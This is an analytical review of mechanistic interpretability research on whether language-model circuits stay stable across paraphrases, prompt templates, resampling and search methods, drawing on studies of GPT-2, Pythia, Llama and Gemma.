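The averages suggest that paraphrasing disturbs a circuit much less than reshuffling the original prompts, but they cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, which in their version consist of little more than "The" and a noun. The other two averages include that task. On GPT-2 small, its circuit contains a single edge, which was the same every time, so the perfect score of 1.00 is rather uninformative.

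Leaving out agreement makes the comparison fairer. It also makes paraphrasing look even better, since the averages over the remaining five combinations of model and task are 0.43 for bootstrap resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrasing. Three of the five show how uneven the pattern is:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama (instruction-trained) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
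| IOI, Llama (instruction-trained) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On IOI, paraphrasing and new datasets are practically tied. The advantage of paraphrasing comes from the greater-than task.

The low bootstrap scores are harder to explain. In theory, resampling with replacement should shift an average about as much as drawing a fresh dataset of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise changes individual edges while the general mechanism is more robust to a change in meaning or wording, but a fresh dataset also has sampling noise.

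It seems more likely that the datasets differed in some other way. On IOI, the predictions of the instruction-trained Llama's circuits differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts in the bootstrap test, but on only 22% with new datasets. Resampling alone shouldn't triple the error. The IOI prompts came from a ready-made dataset and a generator, and the bootstrap test may have used the first while the other tests used the second. That can't fully explain the results, because the greater-than task shows a gap in stability without a large gap in error. A difference in sample size could explain the stability gap.

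For these reasons, new datasets are a better baseline for judging paraphrases than the bootstrap is. Against that baseline, the scores of 0.75 and 0.80 agree with Feldhus and colleagues' finding, on much larger models, that an ordinary rewording changes a circuit about as much as a new set of prompts does.

The 0.80 should be interpreted cautiously because it is an average over pairs of circuits that all came from paraphrased data, while Feldhus and colleagues compared each reworded circuit with the original. If each dataset mixes wordings, averaging over them will make the datasets resemble one another, even if individual wordings use quite different edges.

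Second, these circuits are tiny. The search starts from the 30 highest-scoring edges, adds more if they don't connect the input to the output, and prunes the dead ends. In the paper's standard set-up, this left 16 edges for the greater-than task and 7 for IOI on the instruction-trained Llama. With 7 edges, replacing one lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit can also be stable without reproducing the full model's predictions. The agreement circuits for the original Llama had an average overlap of 0.80 across new datasets, yet their predictions differed from the full model's on 77% of prompts.

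### How the result came to sound worse

Other accounts of this research may give the opposite impression. Wu and colleagues credit an earlier study, apparently this one, with showing that paraphrased prompts can yield "dramatically different circuits". The study's first version, from October 2025, can be read that way. Its abstract lists paraphrasing with resampling, new settings and added noise as ways of disturbing the search, then reports high variance without distinguishing between them.

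The later version separates the effects and describes the circuits found under paraphrasing as more stable, but the measurements hardly changed. The first version already reported an overlap under paraphrasing of 0.74–0.89 for the three combinations in the table above, and its bootstrap and new-dataset scores average to the figures in the later version. "Dramatically different" is therefore wrong as a description of the typical result, though individual pairs of circuits vary. For IOI on the instruction-trained Llama, the standard deviation around 0.74 was 0.13, so a pair might overlap by only about 0.5.

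Wu and colleagues' own evidence for unstable circuits is strong, but it comes from prompts built from different templates. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) also tested larger changes in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They varied the syntax, complexity or domain of a task and found median edge overlaps of 0.45–0.55.

### The choice of method, and a bar of 0.8

Both teams found that changing the search method can alter a circuit more than a paraphrase does. Feldhus and colleagues reran their search on the same prompts with a different rule for calculating how sensitive the output is to each edge. The two circuits of 200 edges overlapped by 42% on average, about as little as in their worst case of relabelling. A comparison with the slower automated search by Conmy and colleagues gave an edge overlap of 2–5%, although it used only ten prompt pairs.

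Méloux and colleagues varied the scoring formula, the method for combining scores across prompts, and the values that replace the original activations. They compared each resulting circuit with the most typical one. For the greater-than task on the instruction-trained Llama, switching from the sum of the scores to the median and changing the replacement values cut the overlap to 0.086. This makes it hard to speak of a single circuit for a task, because several sets of edges may explain the behaviour equally well.

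Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how stable each circuit is under bootstrap resampling, for example with the average Jaccard index and the variation in the circuit's error. To reach a Jaccard index of 0.8, two circuits of equal size would have to share about 89% of their edges, so circuits of 200 edges would have to share 178 and circuits of 7 edges would have to be identical.

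Few circuits would reach 0.8. In the paper's bootstrap test, only GPT-2 small's single-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement did, while the others scored between 0.33 and 0.69. The split-half scores from Feldhus and colleagues are also below 0.8 for all five of their models, although splitting the data is a somewhat different test. The average of 0.799 for paraphrasing falls just short, but a lower score across paraphrases may reflect a real change in what the model does.

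The index also gives every edge equal weight, so a circuit could keep the few edges that carry most of the effect and still score low because many minor ones were replaced. Méloux and colleagues recognize this and suggest that a weighted index might reveal a stable core of edges, with changes confined to the edges around it.

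## Why do some templates produce different circuits for the same task?

A template can change a circuit because it changes where the relevant information appears in the sentence and which cues indicate the answer. The effect is clearest in studies that extract a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, circuits for some subject-verb agreement templates share almost no edges with circuits for others, a far larger difference than researchers found after rewording an instruction. The gap between these results comes partly from what the models do and partly from how the teams measured overlap.

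### A separate circuit for every prompt

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, on agreement, IOI and greater-than tasks. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts spread over its templates and scored every edge on each prompt separately with CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG.

They compared the prompts in two ways. First, they found the number of edges at which average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2, kept that many edges for each prompt, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of prompts. Second, they ranked all the model's edges by importance on each prompt and plotted the rankings in two dimensions with UMAP, which places similar rankings close together. This plot has no cut-off, so a pattern that appears in both comparisons can't just be a product of the chosen circuit size.

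For the agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into the same two groups in both comparisons. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no overlap. Random variation between prompts can't explain this, because it would also lower the overlap within each group.

Wu and colleagues built the agreement prompts from 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. In six of the frames, the noun that decides the verb is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent", which continues with "likes". In the other nine, it comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and". This difference may explain the groups. When the noun comes last, components at that position can read its number directly. When it comes several words earlier, an attention head must first copy the information forward, so the two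 circuits must differ somewhere. But their near-zero overlap suggests that they share little of even the final step from number to verb form, which the noun's position would not explain.

The team reports that circuits also depend on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M, but some of this evidence is weaker. On IOI in GPT-2 small, average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even when circuits had 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's total. The overlap scores for IOI therefore compare very large circuits that still reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

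The greater-than task hardly tests rewording. Every prompt has the form "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", and the "templates" seem to differ only in x, the tens digit of the starting year. The circuits for digits 1 to 9 form a smooth continuum instead of separate clusters, and even prompts with the same digit have fairly dissimilar circuits. This is evidence that the circuit changes with the number in the prompt.

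### Borrowing a circuit from another prompt

Low overlap leaves open whether one prompt's circuit would work on another. Wu and colleagues tried this with two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, which means that they shared about 164 edges. The table gives the probability of the right verb form minus the probability of the wrong one:

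| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit borrowed from the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

With the borrowed circuit, the model preferred the wrong verb form after "The teachers the parent". Wu and colleagues conclude that the circuit drove the output in the opposite direction from the one intended. (They describe the intended verb as plural, but this prompt needs a singular one.)

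The score of −0.224 could mean that the borrowed circuit had no effect, rather than that it pushed the model the wrong way. In this test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, here "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit that did nothing would therefore leave the model with its score on the corrupted prompt, which is probably negative. Without that score for comparison, −0.224 fits either explanation. The circuit fails in both cases, but adjusting it would be harmful only if it pushed the model the wrong way.

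The circuit transferred fairly well in the other direction. On the prompt about senators, the other prompt's circuit scored 0.257, compared with 0.336 for the prompt's own. Both transfers involve the same two circuits and the same 164 shared edges, so the overlap score could not have predicted that one would fail and the other succeed. This single pair of prompts shows that such failures happen, but not how often.

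### Tracing one prompt with ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found that circuits vary with the template, using a method that needs no corrupted prompt. The variation in the earlier results is therefore less likely to come only from patching, where the circuit depends on the corrupted prompt as well as the clean one.

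Their method, ACC++, explains why each attention head attends where it does. To decide how much weight to put on a token, a head first calculates a score:

score = **x**_d · Ω**x**_s

Here **x**_d is the residual stream at the attending position, such as the final "to" in an IOI prompt. **x**_s is the residual stream at a position it may attend to, such as "Mary", and Ω is a fixed matrix specific to the head.

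ACC++ splits this score into small contributions. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs **o**ᵢ of all earlier components. The matrix is also a sum, of parts that each have a strength σₖ and a pair of directions **u**ₖ and **v**ₖ, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition provides. Substituting both sums gives

score = Σᵢ Σₖ σₖ (**o**ᵢ · **u**ₖ)(**v**ₖ · **x**_s)

Each term is one earlier component's contribution along one direction. Franco and colleagues call what the component writes along that direction a signal.

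The head then turns its scores into weights that add up to 1. A signal that raises every token's score equally doesn't change these weights, so ACC++ estimates each signal's effect on the final weight instead of on the score. It removes signals one by one, starting with the most influential, until the weight falls below a threshold, which for IOI is 2.5 times an even share. If a head can attend to 20 tokens, an even share is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.125. If the head puts a weight of 0.60 on "Mary", the signals that ACC++ removes to bring this below 0.125 become edges in the circuit.

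ACC++ does the same for signals at the position that receives the attention. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards through the model, using activations from a single forward pass. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits have 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. They are incomplete because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

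### Name order in one model, wording in another

Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders ("John and Mary … John" and "Mary and John … John"), with 100 prompts for each combination. The wordings differ in details such as whether the sentence begins with "Then" or "While". They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by their Jaccard overlap, counting two edges as the same only if they also used the same direction.

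In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order ("John and Mary" or "Mary and John"), and the wording made no clear difference within them. Swapping the names is about as mild as a paraphrase can be, but it affected the circuits more than rewriting the sentence around the names. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order.

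Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, fitted neither pattern. Its circuits tended to separate by name order, but several groups contained both orders and various wordings. Franco and colleagues think the circuits respond to finer details of the prompt than name order and wording, the two the team tracked, so these mixed groups don't mean the circuits are stable.

The groups became clearer as the comparison became more detailed, moving from components to edges and then to edges with directions. Two templates can therefore use mostly the same heads but differ in the signals passed between those heads. For example, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a Name Mover Head, appears in typical circuits for both name orders. But the signals it receives at the final "to" have a negative cosine similarity between the two orders, meaning they point in partly opposite directions.

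To learn what those signals represent, Franco and colleagues collected texts in which they were strong and had a language model describe what the texts shared. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the Name Mover Head uses that mark to find the answer. This can't work when the answer comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In that case, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure and repetition. The team acknowledges that the descriptions are only suggestive, but a plausible reason for the split is that each name order gives the model different cues to use.

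Head 9 in layer 5, by contrast, received almost identical signals under both name orders. In another case, one head in the first template and a different head in the second received similar signals, so the two heads may have had the same function.

Clustering shows that circuits differ consistently between templates, but the difference between two groups may be only one extra step. Among the templates that Franco and colleagues compared in Pythia-160M, one has people "working at" a place and another has them "commuting to" it. The circuits for one example prompt from each template were highly similar. One difference was that "commuting to" adds a second "to" to the sentence, and the model used head 5 in layer 4 to mark the final "to" as the one that introduces the recipient.

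### Is a complete task circuit out of reach?

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". They argue that no finite set of prompts could reveal every part that the model uses, because different templates trigger different circuits and people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates. They also conclude that nobody could reliably predict how adjusting a task circuit would affect a prompt in an unfamiliar template.

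They also see this as a flaw in the models. A person can solve every IOI prompt with one rule, so a model that needs several circuits is storing redundant procedures when it could have learned a single, more compact one. In their experiments, training models with mostly zero weights did not clearly fix this.

The conclusion about task circuits depends on new templates continuing to produce new circuits rather than falling into a few groups. Templates formed two groups both on agreement in GPT-2 small, across 15 sentence frames, and on IOI, across 30 combinations of wording and name order. If that pattern continued, a researcher could cover most of a task with a handful of circuits. A handful may not be enough for Pythia-160M, because its groups follow the wording and a task can be worded in many ways. A direct test would add templates one at a time and record how often a new one needs edges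 that no earlier template used.

The argument about redundant procedures also assumes that different edges mean different algorithms. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that this inference is unreliable. They found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit still scored the correct name above the other one on every prompt. When they instead removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

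They found a circuit for the task with only three edges, and the search still found good circuits after they excluded any one of those edges. Two circuits can therefore have almost no overlap even when the task, prompts and model are the same.

The template groups still need an explanation. Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ, whereas Wu and colleagues applied the same neutral search to every prompt and still found that the results grouped by template. Something about the template must determine which edges score highest. But other edges may also be able to perform the task, and if a model has many workable routes, a small difference between templates might be enough to shift it from one to another.

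A weaker version of the conclusion still holds, namely that a circuit found on some templates is not guaranteed to apply to others. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That would make task circuits stable by definition, so it would help only if researchers could tell in advance which circuit a prompt will use. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to do this.

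### One prompt compared with the whole task

Single-prompt circuits also differ because they are noisy. In *Query Circuits*, a separate project from the template study, Wu and Barez (2026) compared them with a task circuit averaged over 1,000 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The average Jaccard index between a single-prompt circuit and the task circuit was about 0.3, and 30–50% of the edges in a single-prompt circuit also appeared in the task circuit. Circuits from different prompts overlapped by about 0.3 too.

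They looked more closely at seven circuits of 500 edges each: the task circuit, the circuit for one randomly chosen prompt, and the circuits for five of its "paraphrases". On IOI, these paraphrases are other prompts from the dataset, usually with different names and objects. All seven circuits shared 66 edges. If the edges had been picked at random, even two circuits would have shared only about eight. The circuits do seem to have a common core, but it makes up only 13% of each one.

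Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one for the original prompt. The model may not have used them on that prompt, or the search may have missed them. With 1,000 edges, single-prompt circuits recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while the task circuit recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and attribution scores that treat each edge in isolation, problems that averaging over many prompts reduces.

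Because of this noise, a circuit found on one version of a prompt can work better on another version than that version's own circuit. Wu and Barez exploited this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit for each of the ten versions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and kept the circuit that best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original question.

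They scored the circuits with a variant of faithfulness that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes a circuit equally for falling short of the model's effect and for exceeding it. The best of the ten circuits scored about 0.6 with only 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model. The usual search on the original question alone needed around 200,000 edges to reach that score.

Taking the best of ten attempts improves the score no matter how the attempts are generated, and adding random noise to the edge scores also helped on the one MMLU subject where the researchers tried it. But paraphrases worked better than noise, so at least some circuits found on a reworded question capture what the model does on the original, even when the search on the original fails.

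Noise explains only part of the difference between circuits. If it were the only cause, averaging the edge scores over a question and its paraphrases should have beaten the search on the question alone, but it did not. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may discard edges that matter only for the original wording. In that case, single-prompt circuits would differ both because the search is unreliable and because the model does something slightly different for each prompt.

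### Why instruction paraphrases looked milder

The studies that found small changes under paraphrase differ from the template studies in several ways at once:

| Study | Circuits compared | What differed | Model | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Single prompts | Agreement template | GPT-2 small | Almost 0 between the two groups |
| Wu and Barez | Single prompts | IOI prompt | GPT-2 small | About 0.3 |
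| Méloux and colleagues | Averages over many prompts | Paraphrased IOI dataset | GPT-2 small | 0.89 |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Averages over many pairs | Grading instruction | Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53–0.75 |

**Model size.** GPT-2 small produced both the lowest and the highest overlap in the table, so small models don't always have unstable circuits. Franco and colleagues came closest to testing size directly by running the same IOI prompts through three models. Circuits in the largest, Gemma-2 2B, grouped least clearly by template, but GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M responded to different features of the prompt even though they are about the same size. Gemma-2 2B is also much smaller than the models that Feldhus and colleagues studied, so these results can't show how a change of template affects a model with 12 billion parameters.

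Overlap scores can change considerably with the number of edges kept in each circuit. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared circuits from models before and after training to follow instructions, rather than circuits from different templates. For Llama, the edge overlap was 0.67 when the circuits contained the top 10 edges and 0.47 when they contained the top 1,000. For Gemma, it fell from 0.67 to 0.40. On the grading tasks, larger circuits often overlapped more. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two studies may therefore mean little if their circuits differ in size. But circuit size can't explain the two agreement groups, which also appeared when Wu and colleagues ranked every edge in the model.

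Whether a circuit comes from a single prompt or an average over many explains a good deal of the variation within a task. Averaging over mixed templates can hide differences between them, so the 0.89 for paraphrased IOI datasets is compatible with separate circuits for each name order. Wu and Barez also show how far a single-prompt circuit can be from the average for its task.

But averaging can't be the full explanation. The agreement circuits came from single prompts and still overlapped substantially within each group. Feldhus and colleagues averaged over many sentences but used only one version of the instruction for each circuit, so they did not mix wordings. A researcher could separate the two explanations by applying their design to the agreement task, averaging over many prompts within each sentence frame and then comparing the averaged circuits across frames. If the overlap stayed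 near zero, noise in single-prompt circuits could not be the cause.

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the sentence being assessed, so the model can assess it as before. A new agreement template may move the noun that the verb must agree with, and a new name order changes which cues identify the recipient. These changes plausibly affect the circuit more than rewording does. The grading results fit this idea, because the overlap fell further when Feldhus and colleagues renamed the labels that identify each text.

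The IOI experiment by Franco and colleagues tests this idea by varying structure and wording separately while using the same tracing method throughout. As expected, reversing the names changed GPT-2 small's circuits, while rewording the rest of the sentence had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, however, the circuits varied with the wording. How much a rewording disrupts a circuit therefore depends on the cues the model has learned to use, and a researcher can't judge that from the sentence alone.

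## Does a circuit found on one kind of prompt work on another?

A circuit found on one kind of prompt often works on another, even when a new search on the second kind would find many different edges. Wu and colleagues swapped two agreement circuits and showed that the overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether one will transfer. Successful transfer can also be misleading, because the circuit may solve the new prompts in a way that the full model doesn't.

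### Prompts that should break the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tried to mislead GPT-2 small by repeating the second name, but they tested only the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tested the IOI circuit, because its rule of removing the repeated name can't select an answer when both names are repeated. They inserted "Mary was happy" into the store example, just before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. A harder version also adds "Mary sat on a bench". The correct answer is "Mary" in both versions, but a circuit that suppressed the most repeated name would output "John" in the harder one.

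The table shows the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, over 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse on the new prompts. Its average margin corresponds to a probability of about 89% for "Mary" over "John" when "Mary" occurs twice, and about 77% when she occurs three times. The original circuit got nearly every prompt right. A circuit that explains the model should do worse where the model does worse, so this result is evidence against the circuit as an explanation.

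Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits. The original circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from the second "Mary", because "Mary" never repeats in the original prompts. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with average values, which removes the information that "Mary" is repeated. The later heads then suppress "John", the only repeated name they can detect. In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. The team called this "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject.

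They then searched for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts. All 26 heads and 110 edges of the original circuit reappeared. Restoring 10 edges from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third lowered the circuit's scores to somewhat below the model's. The search began with the original circuit, which favours reuse, but they also scanned the whole model for new heads that affected the answer and found no important ones.

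They concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. The heads did keep their roles, but the conclusion overrates the original circuit as an explanation, because without the added edges it gives the right answers for the wrong reason. Name order also mattered, as in Franco and colleagues' per-prompt circuits. The model did better when "Mary" came first, apparently because an early-layer head attends mostly to whichever name appears first.

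### Ordinary prompts on which circuits fail

A circuit can also fail on the kind of prompt it came from. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures by examining the worst results instead of the average. It tested the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and a four-layer model's circuit for predicting the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

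They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's, which is 0 when the two are identical. If the model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of less than 1%. For each circuit, they sampled a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
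| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit held up well. Its top answer was a permissible year even on its ten worst prompts. The IOI circuit failed on some ordinary prompts. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The full model answered "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favoured "Jacob", and "Stephen" was not among its top three answers.

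The circuit did especially badly on prompts with a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. However, their data included only eight objects, and a basketball and a ring also appeared among the ten worst cases. It is safer to conclude that the object matters, although the standard account of the circuit gives it no role.

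In these tests, the corrupted prompt had the same place and object as the clean one. When the researchers dropped this restriction, the average divergence for IOI rose from 0.59 to 5.15. They argue that the harsher test is fair because the circuit shouldn't need to know the place or object. But that test also feeds conflicting details into the rest of the model, so the failures with matched prompts are stronger evidence against the circuit.

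A transfer test on paraphrases therefore needs the failure rate on the original wording as a baseline. Otherwise, a researcher might blame the paraphrase for a failure that the word "necklace" would have caused with the original wording too.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, goes much further in testing whether different circuits do different things. Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, and the same five words again. The model should then produce the target, which it can do in two steps. One head marks each word with the word before it, and an induction head uses those marks to find the earlier sequence and copy the word that followed it. The rule is the same for common and rare words.

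The team sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and added a mixed condition. They then ran ACDC, the slower search by Conmy and colleagues, three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

As the earlier overlap scores showed, circuits for different bands differed only slightly more than repeated circuits for the same band. To find out whether the differences mattered, the team tested every circuit on new prompts from all five conditions. This gives a 5 × 5 transfer matrix for each model and run, with each circuit's score on its own condition along the diagonal. If the model handled each band differently, the diagonal scores would stand out. They barely did:

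| Model | Own condition | Other conditions | Rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 39% | 43% | 29% |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 90% | 93% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 86% | 92% | 72% |

The last two columns show a limit to this result. In the largest model, circuits found on more common words got only 72% of the rarer-word prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the rarer-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, so the gap need not reflect a different mechanism. Still, anyone relying on one of the smaller circuits would often get wrong answers on rarer words.

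The team also looked for a core of edges common to all five conditions. These edges recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Including every edge found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70 million parameters. A strict intersection therefore leaves out edges that the shared computation needs, because each search may miss a few. The 66 edges common to Wu and Barez's seven IOI circuits may understate the real core for the same reason.

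The team also added edges described as unique to one condition to the strict core, and the gain on other conditions was 81–97% as large as on the condition itself. But in all five models, the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added every edge outside the core, including those that several conditions share. If so, it shows again that the full circuits transfer, but gives little information about the edges unique to one condition.

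### Swapping internal states

A circuit could transfer because it contains two mechanisms, each active on a different kind of prompt. The interchange test uses the full model instead of the circuit. The researcher takes two prompts with different targets, copies the residual stream at the final position from the first prompt into a run on the second, and checks whether the model now produces the first prompt's target.

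In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time when the prompts came from different bands. Using two prompts from the same band instead changed the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. So these models store the needed information in a form that works for both rare and common words.

This is weaker evidence about how the model obtained that information. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160m and layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b. By then, the residual stream may already contain the answer, and two different computations could write the same answer in the same format. Swapping an intermediate result would test this better.

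The model's prediction did settle later for rare words, at 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not explain the delay, but it also appeared when they ran only the extracted circuits.

### A test with two real mechanisms

To check that the method doesn't always report one mechanism, the team built a case with two. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. One cue meant the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorized.

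Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, switching off the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorized answers, while switching off the MLP blocks impaired recall but not copying. So before searching for any circuit, the team knew that the two rules used different parts of the model.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and a circuit tested on the other rule scored 58%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when they are cleanly separate, but it might miss a mixture in an ordinary language model, where the mechanisms could overlap much more.

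A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results to the copying task. Circuits did at most 1.9 percentage points better on their own frequency band than on others, and the edges found in most conditions recovered almost all of the accuracy.

None of this varied the phrasing. The copying prompts have no grammar, and their layout stays the same. The closest to a new template was a version for Pythia-160m without the ten random distractor words. A circuit found on those shorter prompts got 80% of the standard ones right, compared with 92% for the standard circuit, even though the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.54. That is encouraging, but removing the distractors is a simpler change than moving the subject of a sentence.

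The search also ignores token positions, as the team acknowledges. This matters less when prompts share a fixed layout, but when paraphrases move words around, it could make a circuit seem to transfer better than it does.

### Why many circuits can do one job

Researchers may find different circuits for the same computation because more than one explanation can meet the standard criteria, a problem called non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every candidate. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and different algorithms that each matched the network's internal states perfectly.

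Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in real language models. For example, one test question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", but the model must first identify Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba" in this example. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. For some of the questions where copying all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. The effects carried over to rephrasings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions.

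Models can also compensate when a component is disabled. In IOI, backup heads replace the Name Movers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer and found that another increased its contribution. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found similar but imperfect compensation for many individual heads in Pythia-1b, especially in later layers.

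Some of this may not be repair. In IOI, certain heads lower the score of the name that the Name Movers promote. Once the Name Movers are removed, there is less promotion to counteract, so these heads lower the score less. McDougall and colleagues calculated in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that two such heads account for 39% of the apparent repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) presents evidence that heads already counteract each other in this way in the undamaged model, so nothing needs to switch on in response to the damage.

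When part of a model is damaged, other parts can compensate, which explains how a search can return different circuits for the same computation. If either of two edges is enough, a search like ACDC may discard whichever it tests first and keep the other, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. But compensation after damage doesn't show that the model itself switches to a different circuit when a prompt is paraphrased.

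Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. He searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The median pair of circuits barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of 0.04. Their behaviour also agreed barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

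This is a serious objection to assuming that any two circuits for a task are equivalent. However, about a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and his settings included very different definitions of success. In the copying study, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The two results are compatible if only circuits that have been shown to perform the task are interchangeable.

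Mahale's grid also included two versions of the prompt, but the choice between them made little difference. He converted each circuit into a statement about its size and the layers it mainly used, and the statements differed for 73.2% of circuit pairs. Fixing the prompt version lowered that share to 72.3%, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%.

### When the answer changes too

In the examples so far, the model mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a prompt. When rewording a prompt makes the model fail, its mechanism seems more likely to differ between the two versions.

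In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) argues that a model generalizes better if it uses the same circuit across variations of a task. He gives every edge an importance score and compares the rankings, which avoids having to choose a cut-off. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on addition problems with one to eight digits in each number. The 64 combinations of lengths formed roughly five families, and problems with the longer number first fell into a different family from those with the longer number second. Swapping the two numbers, which leaves the sum the same, changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases.

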